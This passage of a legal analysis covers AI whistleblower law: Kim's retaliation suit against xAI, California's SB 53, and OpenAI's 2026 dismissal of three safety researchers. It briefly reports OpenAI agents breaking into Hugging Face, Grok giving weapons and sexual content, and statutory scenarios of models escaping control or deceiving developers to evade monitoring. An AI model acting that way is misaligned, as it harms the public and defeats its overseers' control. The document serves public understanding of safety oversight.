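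During the meeting Kim phoned Hendrycks, who said there was no basis for the dismissal. Later that night Hendrycks told Kim that he had argued with Ba again and that Ba had kept changing his reasons. Kim wrote to Musk asking for his job back and got no reply.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when asked about the suit, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. By mid-November 2026 the press had reported no later answer from them, no ruling and no attempt to move the case to arbitration. Many technology companies require staff to take disputes to a private arbitrator, and federal law generally makes judges enforce such agreements. If Kim signed one, xAI could probably keep his case away from a jury and most of the evidence out of public view.

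Hendrycks would be an important witness, but his neutrality could be questioned because he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that named Kim its president the week before Kim sued. Messages that Ba, Musk and Hendrycks sent in September 2025 would be better evidence of why Kim lost his job. Ba left xAI in February 2026.

### Which reports section 1102.5 protects

Kim worked in Palo Alto, so California employment law applies to him even though SpaceX has its headquarters in Texas. *Section 1102.5* of the California Labor Code (2024) forbids employers to retaliate against an employee for reporting information that the employee has reasonable cause to believe discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. The section protects an employee who is wrong about the violation, as long as the belief was reasonable.

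The section also requires the report to go to one of three kinds of recipient: a government or law enforcement agency, someone who has authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to uncover the violation, look into it or put it right. It also protects testimony to a public body that is holding an inquiry. It does not list journalists or outside researchers, and disclosure to them became an issue when OpenAI dismissed three researchers in 2026.

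Ba and Musk both had authority over Kim, and a head of legal can normally investigate violations. The complaint also counts reports to Hendrycks, which are less certain to qualify. If Hendrycks was an outside adviser with no authority over Kim, he fits none of the three descriptions. Kim also told Alex Pan, a member of the safety team, who may have had no power to correct anything. These doubts matter little if Kim can prove that he told Ba, Lim and Musk the same things.

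Three features of the law help people who work on safety:

- It applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job. Without this rule, xAI could argue that a member of the safety team who reports a bad test result is merely doing what the company pays him for.
- It covers an employee who has not yet reported anything, if the employer retaliates because it believes he may, as CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections* points out. Kim could therefore rely on the presentation he never gave, if he shows that Ba wanted to prevent it.
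- The recipient may already know about the problem. The California Supreme Court decided this in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the case of a bartender who had complained to a nightclub's owner about unpaid wages. xAI cannot defeat the claim by saying that Ba had heard it all before.

The law makes an exception for employers who act against staff for breaching trade secret confidentiality. The reports Kim describes all went to people inside xAI or advising it, so the exception should do little to weaken his claim.

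Employees can also refuse to take part in an activity that would break the law, but a reasonable belief that it would do so may not be enough to protect them. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a California appeal court held that the employee must show that the activity would actually have broken the law. An engineer who refuses to work on a release therefore runs a greater legal risk than one who reports it and keeps working. Kim's lawyers refer once to his "protected refusal to participate in violations", but they describe no refusal. In their account, he complained, proposed changes and carried on with his work.

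### Turning a danger into a violation

Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight had to connect each of Kim's safety concerns to a law that xAI might have broken. The main connections are these:

| Safety concern | Law cited | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Grok could explain how to make bombs or biological weapons | A federal ban on distributing such information | The company must know that the recipient intends a violent federal crime |
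| Grok favoured some racial groups over others | A California statement of principles on AI | It gives private developers no specific orders |
| xAI misrepresented Grok to consumers as safe and unbiased | California's consumer protection and unfair competition laws | Kim must have reported facts that revealed this |

The weapons theory sounds the most serious but fits the law poorly. The complaint refers to users whom xAI "knew or had reason to know" intended violence, but the federal provision it cites, 18 U.S.C. 842(p)(2)(B), requires actual knowledge of the person's intention. A company that carelessly releases a chatbot to millions of people usually doesn't know what any one of them plans to do. As an engineer, Kim did not need to understand the provision as well as a prosecutor would, but a judge would still ask why he thought xAI was violating it or any similar law.

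The discrimination theory relies on section 11549.63 of California's Government Code, which says that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI systems. The legislature passed it in 2024 as part of a law on state agencies' use of generative AI. A chatbot that expresses prejudice does not necessarily break any other law either. Most hateful speech is legal in the United States, and discrimination law mainly concerns how businesses treat people such as customers and job applicants. Kim's argument would be stronger if his report showed that Grok gave worse service to users of a particular race, or that employers were using it to choose staff.

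The consumer theory is the most promising. California forbids companies to tell consumers that a product has qualities it lacks. If xAI was advertising Grok as fair and accurate while an internal study showed that it was not, xAI was already violating the law, and Kim would not have to prove that anyone had been hurt. The complaint says that he believed xAI was misleading consumers, but it does not quote him telling anyone so. A report has to contain the facts that make a violation likely, though it need not name the law. His August report may contain those facts, and his sending it to the legal department suggests he saw a legal problem.

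Kim alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model, Grok Code 1, to avoid safety tests required by European Union rules, until Musk intervened. This allegation probably does not help this claim. Section 1102.5 covers American federal, state and local law, so a breach of European rules does not count by itself, and Kim does not say that he was the person who reported it.

The complaint also calls Kim's warnings prescient because Grok later produced sexual images of real people, including minors, without their consent. This may impress a jury, but none of the warnings in the complaint was specifically about such images. The legal question is what he reasonably believed when he made his reports. California's SB 53 has protected some reports of catastrophic danger since January 2026, even where no other law is broken, but Kim had lost his job by then.

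### Violations that have not happened yet

Kim's lawyers write that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". It is unclear whether section 1102.5 protects such a prediction. The section covers reports of information that "discloses a violation" and refusals to take part in activity that "would result in a violation". xAI could argue that the legislature chose to cover future violations only for refusals.

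Kim could reply that this reading would defeat the law's purpose, since an employee who discovered a planned fraud could not safely report it until the victims had lost their money. Federal law gives this argument some support. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also uses the present tense, protecting staff who report conduct that they reasonably believe "constitutes a violation" of certain fraud laws. In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), the US Labor Department's review board held that this protection also covers reports of violations that are likely to happen. The decision does not bind California's courts, but they could adopt its reasoning.

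Even on that reading, the violation must be likely and reasonably specific. A warning that the company will release a model on Friday without a legally required test should qualify. Kim's complaint of January 2025 was much weaker because it was close to a warning that someone might someday get bomb-making instructions from Grok. His August report has fewer problems because it concerned a model that xAI had already released and, according to Kim, confirmed that the model discriminated against certain racial groups.

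Employees can avoid much of this uncertainty by reporting what the company has already done. For example, an evaluator might find that a model answers dangerous questions that the company's website says it refuses. Reporting that the company tells customers the model refuses these questions, when it answered 40 of the 100 tried, describes a possible current violation of consumer law, while a warning that the model could help terrorists is a prediction.

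### Who has to prove what

If Kim establishes that at least one of his reports qualifies, the court must decide why xAI dismissed him, following the two steps in section 1102.6 of the Labor Code.

First, Kim must show that a protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in his dismissal, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. The report need not have been the main reason.

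xAI must then prove that it would have dismissed him anyway, for legitimate reasons that had nothing to do with his reports. It must do so by clear and convincing evidence, which means showing that this is highly probable. An employer that can make only a fairly good case for its own explanation will lose.

Before 2022 many courts used a test from federal discrimination law that was harder on employees: once the employer offered a lawful reason, the employee had to prove that it was a pretext. The California Supreme Court rejected that test for these claims in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), as Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) explains. Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour, so that shops would have to sell it cheaply and PPG could avoid buying it back. He reported this to the company's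 ethics hotline and later lost his job. PPG said that he had performed badly, and a federal judge dismissed his retaliation claim because he could not show that this reason was a pretext. The state Supreme Court held that he did not have to prove pretext.

Kim's evidence for the first step is mostly timing and hostility. Ba dismissed him one working day after he briefed Musk and in the week of the planned presentation. Ba had also allegedly called AI safety useless. If Hendrycks confirms that Ba kept changing his reasons, a jury could infer that Ba was hiding the real one. But general contempt for safety work does not prove that Ba acted because of a report about a violation of law. He could have ended the project because he thought it wasted money, and an employer is allowed to cancel a safety project it considers useless.

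That explanation could still cause xAI trouble at the second step. The project that was "not working out" had produced Kim's reports, so xAI would have to separate its dissatisfaction with his work from its dissatisfaction with his findings. It would also have to explain why it did not give him other work, since by his account he had built two of the company's main research tools and won promotion within a year. xAI's case would be much stronger with evidence that managers had been documenting poor work since the spring or had decided to close the project before he sent his August report.

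Employers can still win under this test. In *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento* (2022), a county proved that it would have ended an employee's probation because of her insubordination and dishonesty, whatever she had reported. Another appeal court held in *Ververka v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2024) that such proof defeats the claim completely, even if the report contributed to the employer's decision.

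### The 90-day presumption

California made the first step easier in 2024. If an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of protected activity, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer produces evidence against it. The legislature put this presumption in section 98.6 of the Labor Code rather than section 1102.5, which may be why Kim sued under both. Section 98.6 protects the reports covered by section 1102.5 as well as a wider range of employee rights.

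The 90-day period before Kim's dismissal began on 17 June 2025. His repeated warning about weapons in July and his August report fall within it. His complaints of December 2024 and January 2025 came too early, but he can still use them as ordinary evidence. The presumption helps Kim less if xAI gives a credible reason for dismissing him, and it does not make a report about a lawful danger protected.

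The rule should also affect how employees and managers behave. A researcher who renews a serious concern in writing starts a new 90-day period if the new report is also protected. A company that plans to dismiss someone for poor work has good reason to record its decision before that person's next report.

### Dismissal against public policy

Kim also relies on the California courts' rule against dismissals that violate public policy. The rule comes from *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), in which the California Supreme Court let Gordon Tameny claim damages from the oil company that had dismissed him, he alleged, for refusing to help fix petrol prices. The policy must be fundamental, benefit the public and have a basis in a constitution, statute or regulation.

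The closest precedent for a safety dispute is *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998). Richard Green, who inspected aircraft parts, told managers that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection. After the company dismissed him, the California Supreme Court let him sue because federal regulations on aircraft safety expressed a fundamental public policy. He only had to reasonably suspect that the company was breaking those regulations. An employee who inspects AI models has far fewer safety regulations to cite.

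Kim bases this claim partly on the Labor Code sections, so to that extent it depends on the same questions as his other claims. But he also relies directly on the state's principles for AI, which call for "proactive guardrails" against potential risks such as bioterrorism and cyberattacks. If a judge accepted those principles as a fundamental policy, Kim might not need to show that xAI was about to break any other law, and the claim could protect some warnings that alleged only danger.

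A judge could reasonably refuse, because employers need to know in advance what the policy requires of them, and a developer cannot tell from a general call for guardrails which tests to run. Kim would also lose the advantage of *Lawson*. In a public policy claim, he would have to prove that his protected conduct was a substantial reason for the dismissal, and xAI would not have to meet the clear and convincing standard.

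### What an employee can recover

An employee who wins under section 1102.5 can recover lost pay and benefits and compensation for emotional distress. A jury can add punitive damages if there is clear and convincing evidence that the company acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and that a senior figure took part in or approved the conduct. A co-founder such as Ba may well be senior enough. The employer can also owe the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, a negligible sum for SpaceX. A 2020 change to the law matters more, because it lets judges order a losing employer to pay the employee's legal fees, which makes it easier for a dismissed employee to find a lawyer.

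At an AI developer, the largest loss is often equity. Kim says that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his shares from vesting, but he gives no figures. On the four-year schedule common at start-ups, an employee who leaves after 17 months, as he did, forfeits about 65% of the original grant:

(48 − 17) ÷ 48 = 65%

To recover the value of those shares, he would have to persuade a jury that he would have stayed long enough to earn them. He says that most of the safety team left after his dismissal, and xAI could use this to argue that he would have left too. xAI could also normally deduct what he earns in his new job from his claim for lost pay.

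Kim makes a separate contract claim over the shares, based on the promise of good faith that California law implies in every contract. This promise does not require an employer to have a good reason for dismissing at-will staff, but the California Supreme Court suggested in *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000) that an employer might breach it by dismissing someone to avoid paying compensation already earned. Unvested shares are harder to describe as already earned.

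An employee who wants to return to work can also seek reinstatement under section 98.6, and can ask for a temporary order under sections 1102.61 and 1102.62 while the case continues. To get the order, she has to show reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, which is easier than proving that she will probably win. The judge must consider whether the dismissal would deter other staff from reporting. The order stays in force if the company appeals, but the company can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

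For someone trying to influence a safety decision, such an order could be more useful than damages paid years later. If Kim had obtained one in September 2025, he might have been back in the company that autumn, with access to Grok's test results and a chance to give his presentation. But a judge in a retaliation case decides whether the company punished an employee unlawfully, and would not order xAI to retrain Grok, run the biological tests Kim had proposed or delay the next model. Even if Kim had returned, his managers could have listened to his presentation and changed nothing.

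Kim sued nine months after his dismissal. He asks mainly for money and a declaration that xAI broke the law, and does not ask for reinstatement or any change to Grok. A large award might make other developers more careful about dismissing safety staff, and internal documents that emerge before a trial could help regulators, but neither would come in time to affect the releases he was worried about in 2025.

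An employee with less money than Kim, or with an arbitration agreement, can instead complain to California's Labor Commissioner within a year. The commissioner can investigate and order the employer to reinstate the employee. In 2023, an appeals court ruled in cases against Uber and Lyft that workers' arbitration agreements do not stop the commissioner from suing, because the state never signed them.

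### Why an outside director cannot bring this claim

Section 1102.5 protects employees. CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a public university's posting of the state's official workplace notice, defines an employee as any person employed by an employer. An outside director does not normally fit that definition, because nobody at the company supervises her work and her fee is not a wage. If the stockholders remove her for reporting a violation, she loses an elected office, and section 1102.5 gives her no way to recover it. The public policy claim also requires an employer to have dismissed an employee.

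Some directors are also employees, as Ilya Sutskever was at OpenAI in 2023. If the company had dismissed him as chief scientist for reporting a violation of law, he could have sued over that job, but not over his board seat.

The distinction also affects employees who take their concerns to a director. A report to the full board should qualify, because the board has authority over everyone at the company. One outside director has no such authority alone and is not "another employee" with authority to investigate, so the law may not protect a researcher who confides only in that director. She would be safer also sending the report to her manager or the company's general counsel.

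## California's SB 53: protection for reports of catastrophic risk

Devin Kim's lawyers had to connect each of his warnings about Grok to a law that xAI might have broken. SB 53, a California statute in force since 1 January 2026, makes this easier for later employees. It requires the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so any employee who reports that a developer has departed from its framework is reporting a violation of law. It also protects a smaller group, called "covered employees", when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation of law.

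| Who makes the report | Protection for reporting a violation of the act | Protection for reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Yes | Yes |
| Any other employee | Yes | No |
| Contractor or outside director | No | No |

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 has no such ban and relies on disclosure instead, so a developer that follows its own framework and describes the risks honestly can release a dangerous model without violating the act.

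### Which developers the act covers

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, but only large ones must publish a framework and run an anonymous reporting channel.

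Developers rarely publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders have to estimate which ones qualify as frontier developers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classes only OpenAI as large. That count is probably out of date. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose revenue counts towards the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. Anthropic called itself a frontier developer that the bill would govern in a letter of support quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), and its revenue is far above the threshold. Google and Meta also far exceed the revenue threshold, so each becomes a large frontier developer as soon as it begins training a model above the computing threshold.

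### Which dangers count as catastrophic

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
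- carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The list leaves out some serious dangers. LawAI points out that if criminals use a model to write malicious software and direct the attack themselves, the risk does not qualify, however much damage they do. It could qualify if the model planned and ran the attack without supervision. A chatbot that encouraged hundreds of people to kill themselves, one at a time, would probably fall outside the definition because the deaths would not arise from a single incident. The act also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information already public in a similar form. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

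A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her information shows a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. She does not have to prove that a disaster will happen, and the act sets no minimum probability. A small chance of an engineered pandemic could well be a material risk, but courts will have to decide how likely the harm must be.

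Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which contains the act's protection, applies to warnings about a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organization, reported that the act protects most warnings only after someone has been hurt, but the text does not support this. Although three of the four "critical safety incidents" in the act require actual harm, that definition helps determine which employees are covered, not what they may report.

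### Who is a covered employee

Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code lists four such incidents:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, causing death, injury or property loss;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
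- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this.

The definition clearly covers a researcher who tests models for dangerous capabilities. It may also cover an engineer who protects the company's servers, since part of her job is to prevent the theft of model weights. LawAI thinks a broad reading could include a substantial share of a developer's staff, while a narrow one might include only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. Kim would probably have fallen outside the definition in January 2025, when he ran xAI's research tools and first warned about weapons. He would have had a much better claim after he joined the safety team full time that summer.

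An employee may be able to find out how her company interprets the definition of a covered employee. Every frontier developer must tell its covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending each one a written notice every year and getting an acknowledgment. If she has received an individual notice, the company will find it hard to argue later that she was not covered. If the company only displays a poster, she could ask in writing, before she has anything to report, whether it considers her covered.

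### How a disagreement becomes a violation

Before 2026 a developer that skipped a test promised in its safety framework had usually broken only its own policy. Section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code now requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. It must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of models it uses internally. The act also sets deadlines, and missing one is a violation:

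| What the developer must do | When |
|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report on a new model, which for a large developer includes summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments | Before or at release |
| Report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovering it |
| Tell an appropriate authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours of discovering the risk |
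| Publish a material change to the framework and the reasons for it (large developers) | Within 30 days |
| Send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use (large developers) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

Frontier developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large ones must not mislead people about whether they comply with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt, which may cover a chief executive who calls a model "safe" out of optimism. But if the company announces that its tests found no help with biological weapons, an employee who saw the model give such help in a test can report a suspected violation without having to settle whether the model was safe enough to release.

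These rules are weaker than they look because each developer writes its own framework. The act lists topics that the framework must cover but sets no safety standard, and a company can hardly break a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards". Even more specific promises can be disputed. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI said that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. An employee who reasonably read the framework as the Midas Project did could have reported the release with protection, even if OpenAI's reading was correct.

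### An evaluator who thinks a release breaches the framework

Suppose an evaluator tests models for biological risks. Her company promises in its framework that outside experts will finish testing any model above a certain capability score before its release. The company then releases such a model when the experts still need two more weeks to finish.

The evaluator is a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act. She can report this to her manager, to another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem, to California's attorney general or to a federal authority. She need not estimate how many people the model might kill. The act forbids contracts that prevent such reports, so her confidentiality agreement cannot stop her from making any of them.

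If she reports the plan on the Friday before, the company could argue that it has not yet violated the act, because section 1107.1 covers information that the developer "has violated" it. Kim faces much the same difficulty with predicted violations. She could answer that if the framework says managers will review the outside test before approving a release, they may already have broken it by giving their approval. And if her own tests show that the model gives expert-level help with a pathogen, she can report the danger itself, whether or not the company has violated anything.

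Management could also delete the outside test from the framework on Thursday, release the model on Monday and publish the new version within the 30 days allowed. The evaluator could argue that the published version binds the company until it publishes another, and that leaving the old version online during the release misled the public. The act does not clearly settle the first argument. The second is stronger, because people who read the old framework would believe that the outside experts had finished their work.

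### An engineer who fears a danger the framework ignores

Suppose an engineer builds software that lets the company's model operate equipment in customers' factories. She fears the model could escape its operators' control at a chemical plant and kill hundreds of people. The framework covers weapons and cyberattacks but does not mention industrial equipment.

The danger fits the definition of a catastrophic risk, but the engineer is probably not a covered employee, so the act does not protect her if she reports only the danger. The act would protect an evaluator on the safety team who sent the same memo to the attorney general.

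The engineer therefore needs a violation to report, and the gap in the framework may not be one. The act requires a large developer to describe how it identifies capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but does not list every capability the developer must consider. She may do better to rely on the company's public statements. If the company has announced that it tested the model for loss of control in every use it sells the model for, and she knows that nobody tested it on industrial equipment, she can report a misleading statement. Her report can then explain the danger, because the danger makes the false statement material.

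If she finds no violation, she could give her evidence to a colleague on the safety team, who can report it. The act would protect the colleague's report but not her conversation with him. She could also ask her manager to make assessing the product's catastrophic risks part of her job. If the manager agreed in writing, she would have a good argument that she had become a covered employee.

If the company dismissed the engineer anyway, she might sue under the California courts' rule against dismissals that violate public policy. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that this rule already gives AI employees significant rights without SB 53's heavy burdens. She could argue that SB 53 makes preventing AI catastrophes a fundamental policy of the state. The company would reply that the legislature chose to protect only covered employees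 who report such dangers, and that a court should not undo that choice. The company's argument seems stronger.

### The anonymous channel inside the company

A large frontier developer must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report a violation of the act or a catastrophic danger. Every month, it must tell the person who made the report how its investigation is going and what it has done in response. It therefore needs a way to write to people without knowing their names, such as a numbered case on a website.

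The act does not specify who should run the channel. LawAI warns that employees may not trust one run by lawyers who work for the company or by an executive who might be the subject of a report. The company may also be able to work out who wrote a report, especially if only a few people knew the facts, and the act does not expressly forbid it from trying.

An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, but she is protected against retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. An employee who properly reports a sincere but poorly founded suspicion may therefore have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identifies and dismisses her. Anonymity can also make a strong claim harder to prove, because she would have to show that the company knew or suspected that the report was hers. It would help her to keep a dated record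 of what she reported and of every update she receives.

The general whistleblower statute would probably protect employees who are not covered if they used the channel to report a violation. The act does not require the company to give them access to the channel, but they can report a violation to a manager or a government agency instead.

### What the board's quarterly report does to a director

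The company must share these reports, and its responses to them, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a covered employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the report with that person, but it must still share it with the others. For example, if she accuses the four directors who approved a release, the company must still send her report to the three who voted against it.

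These reports are evidence that a warning reached the board, so they can help stockholders who bring an oversight claim under *Caremark*. The act also gives these stockholders a law that the company may have broken, which the plaintiffs in the SolarWinds case lacked. Directors who knowingly let their company continue violating its framework risk a finding of bad faith.

Directors face less liability when a warning describes a danger but no violation of law, because the business judgment rule will usually protect them if they consider the warning and conclude that the risk is acceptable. The rule will not protect directors who never discuss the warning, although a plaintiff would still have to prove bad faith.

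The quarterly report gives a director who already opposes a release evidence that management may not withhold. She can use her right to inspect the company's records to request the test results behind a warning, and she can have the board's discussion recorded in the minutes. The act requires the company to share "the disclosures and responses", so she can object if management sends only a reassuring summary. At OpenAI, the same material should also reach Zico Kolter, the chair of the Foundation's safety committee.

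The main weakness is that a warning made just after one quarterly report could take almost three months to reach the board, and the company might release the model in the meantime. But the act sets only a minimum frequency for these reports, so a director could ask the board to require that any warning about an unreleased model reach every director before the release.

### How directors and contractors dropped out of the bill

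Wiener's first draft gave every employee the protection that the final act gives only to covered employees. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the March 2025 version protected any employee who reported a "critical risk" to the attorney general, federal authorities or a colleague with authority to investigate it. That version already included the anonymous channel and the quarterly reports to directors. The San Francisco Public Press reports that early drafts also counted contractors, board members and corporate officers as potential whistleblowers.

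An analysis from July 2025, also titled the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes a bill that still protected contractors. It would also have forbidden developers to use contracts to stop outside safety evaluators from warning the authorities. In early September, just before the final votes, legislators rewrote these provisions:

| | July 2025 draft | Final act |
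|---|---|---|
| Who may report a catastrophic danger | Employees and contractors | Covered employees |
| Outside evaluators | Contracts could not silence them | No protection |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| How the harm arises | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model carries out or assists an attack | The model attacks without meaningful human oversight |

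The lower death threshold broadened the definition of catastrophic risk, but most of the other changes narrowed the protection. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September that the amendments answered the concerns of the bill's opponents. It noted that people outside the company who test its models, such as red-teamers and auditors, would have no whistleblower protection.

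Some contractors may still qualify. LawAI thinks that a person who works full time for one developer on a long contract could argue that she is an employee, since California's Labor Code generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. This argument would not help someone who works for an independent testing firm.

The change probably matters little to officers, who are usually also employees. A chief safety officer almost certainly counts as a covered employee. Outside directors lost more. The final act requires that they receive the company's most serious safety warnings every quarter, but does not protect them if they pass one on to the attorney general.

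### Whether the protection is strong enough

Critics of the act object most to how few people it covers. The San Francisco Public Press compared it with federal laws on aviation, cars and railways. It found that those laws protect contractors as well as employees, and that they also cover reports of safety hazards that break no law. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, a whistleblower support group that had backed an early draft, called the narrowing of the act's coverage "concerning".

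Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the compromise. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that developers were worried about their trade secrets. This argument is less convincing here than it would be against protecting disclosures to journalists, because the act protects reports only to government authorities and certain people inside the company. California's public records law does not require the state to release a covered employee's report, and the attorney general must consider trade secrets before passing the report to another agency.

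Critics on both sides also object to the threshold for a catastrophic risk. LawAI fears that employees will stay silent because they cannot tell whether a new danger might kill 49 people or 51, and contrasts the act with New York's law, which covers significant harm to even one person. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that the test was too subjective and that existing law already protected people who reported violations. Both criticisms have some force, since employees must apply a precise number to risks that nobody can measure precisely. The reasonable-cause standard reduces the problem, because an employee can be wrong about the number and still be protected.

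Critics also consider the penalties too small. LawAI puts the fine for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its framework or misleads the public. OpenAI's recent revenue is about $1 million every 13 minutes. Covered employees can also sue over retaliation, which is a greater threat to the company. The order of proof is the same as in Kim's case, and the court may award the employee legal fees and order the company to stop retaliating.

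But as Luskin notes, section 1107.1 does not mention back pay or damages. An employee who reported a violation can seek them under the general whistleblower statute. One who reported only a danger may have to add a claim for dismissal against public policy. Her claim would be stronger than the engineer's because the act expressly protects her report.

A more basic problem is that the authorities may be unable to act on a warning. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a covered employee reports a danger that breaks no law. The attorney general can send the report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, object that the act relies on employees to risk their careers by reporting specific dangers from released models, but does not require the developer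 to report those dangers until harm occurs.

The defenders' best answer is that SB 53 gives employees many more violations to report. The developer's duty to follow its framework, which critics of the whistleblower provisions discuss less, is therefore probably the most useful part of the act for most dissenters. An employee can often prove that a promised test never took place, but will find it much harder to show that a model might kill more than 50 people. The attorney general's power to seek a penalty is also clear only for the broken promise.

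### Enforcement and official guidance

Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties, and only against large frontier developers. As the National Law Review explains, employees can sue over retaliation, but private parties cannot sue under the act to make a company obey its framework. The act gives the attorney general no express power to stop a release. He could seek an order under California's Unfair Competition Law, as the four nonprofits are doing.

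Employees can call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. State law requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review of the call, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the act does not guarantee confidentiality for the rest of an investigation. Officials also need enough technical knowledge to judge a warning. Ganz and Koch report that the attorney general's office announced plans to hire an AI expert. They also cite a survey in which every respondent from a frontier developer had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. Koch founded the organization that ran the survey, and their article does not give the number of respondents.

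Employees' reports are exempt from public records requests, so the attorney general may receive serious warnings without the public learning of them. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymized, combined information about the employees' reports the office has reviewed. By the same date, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. A change could alter which developers' employees the act protects.

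The federal government may try to have the act struck down. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so employees keep their rights under SB 53 unless Congress overrides the act or a court blocks it.

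## Three OpenAI researchers dismissed in 2026: telling people outside the company

SB 53 and California's general whistleblower statute protect reports to managers, certain colleagues and public authorities, but not to independent safety researchers, even though AI developers increasingly ask such researchers to check their work. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, after investigating their contact with one such outside researcher. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. The three say this was a pretext and that talking to outside evaluators was a normal part of working there.

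### How the investigation began

Many recent AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can read these steps for signs that a model is planning something harmful. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper, co-written by Wang and others, arguing that companies should preserve this ability. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, in the summer of 2026 staff at AI companies were discussing new model designs that would reason for longer and write down less.

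Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorized him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

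Korbak also dealt with Greenblatt over an inquiry by METR, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI. OpenAI allowed METR to carry out the limited inquiry after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for it, and METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs. Korbak wrote to Greenblatt both on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

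On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and Balesni says the staff named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies that he leaked anything.

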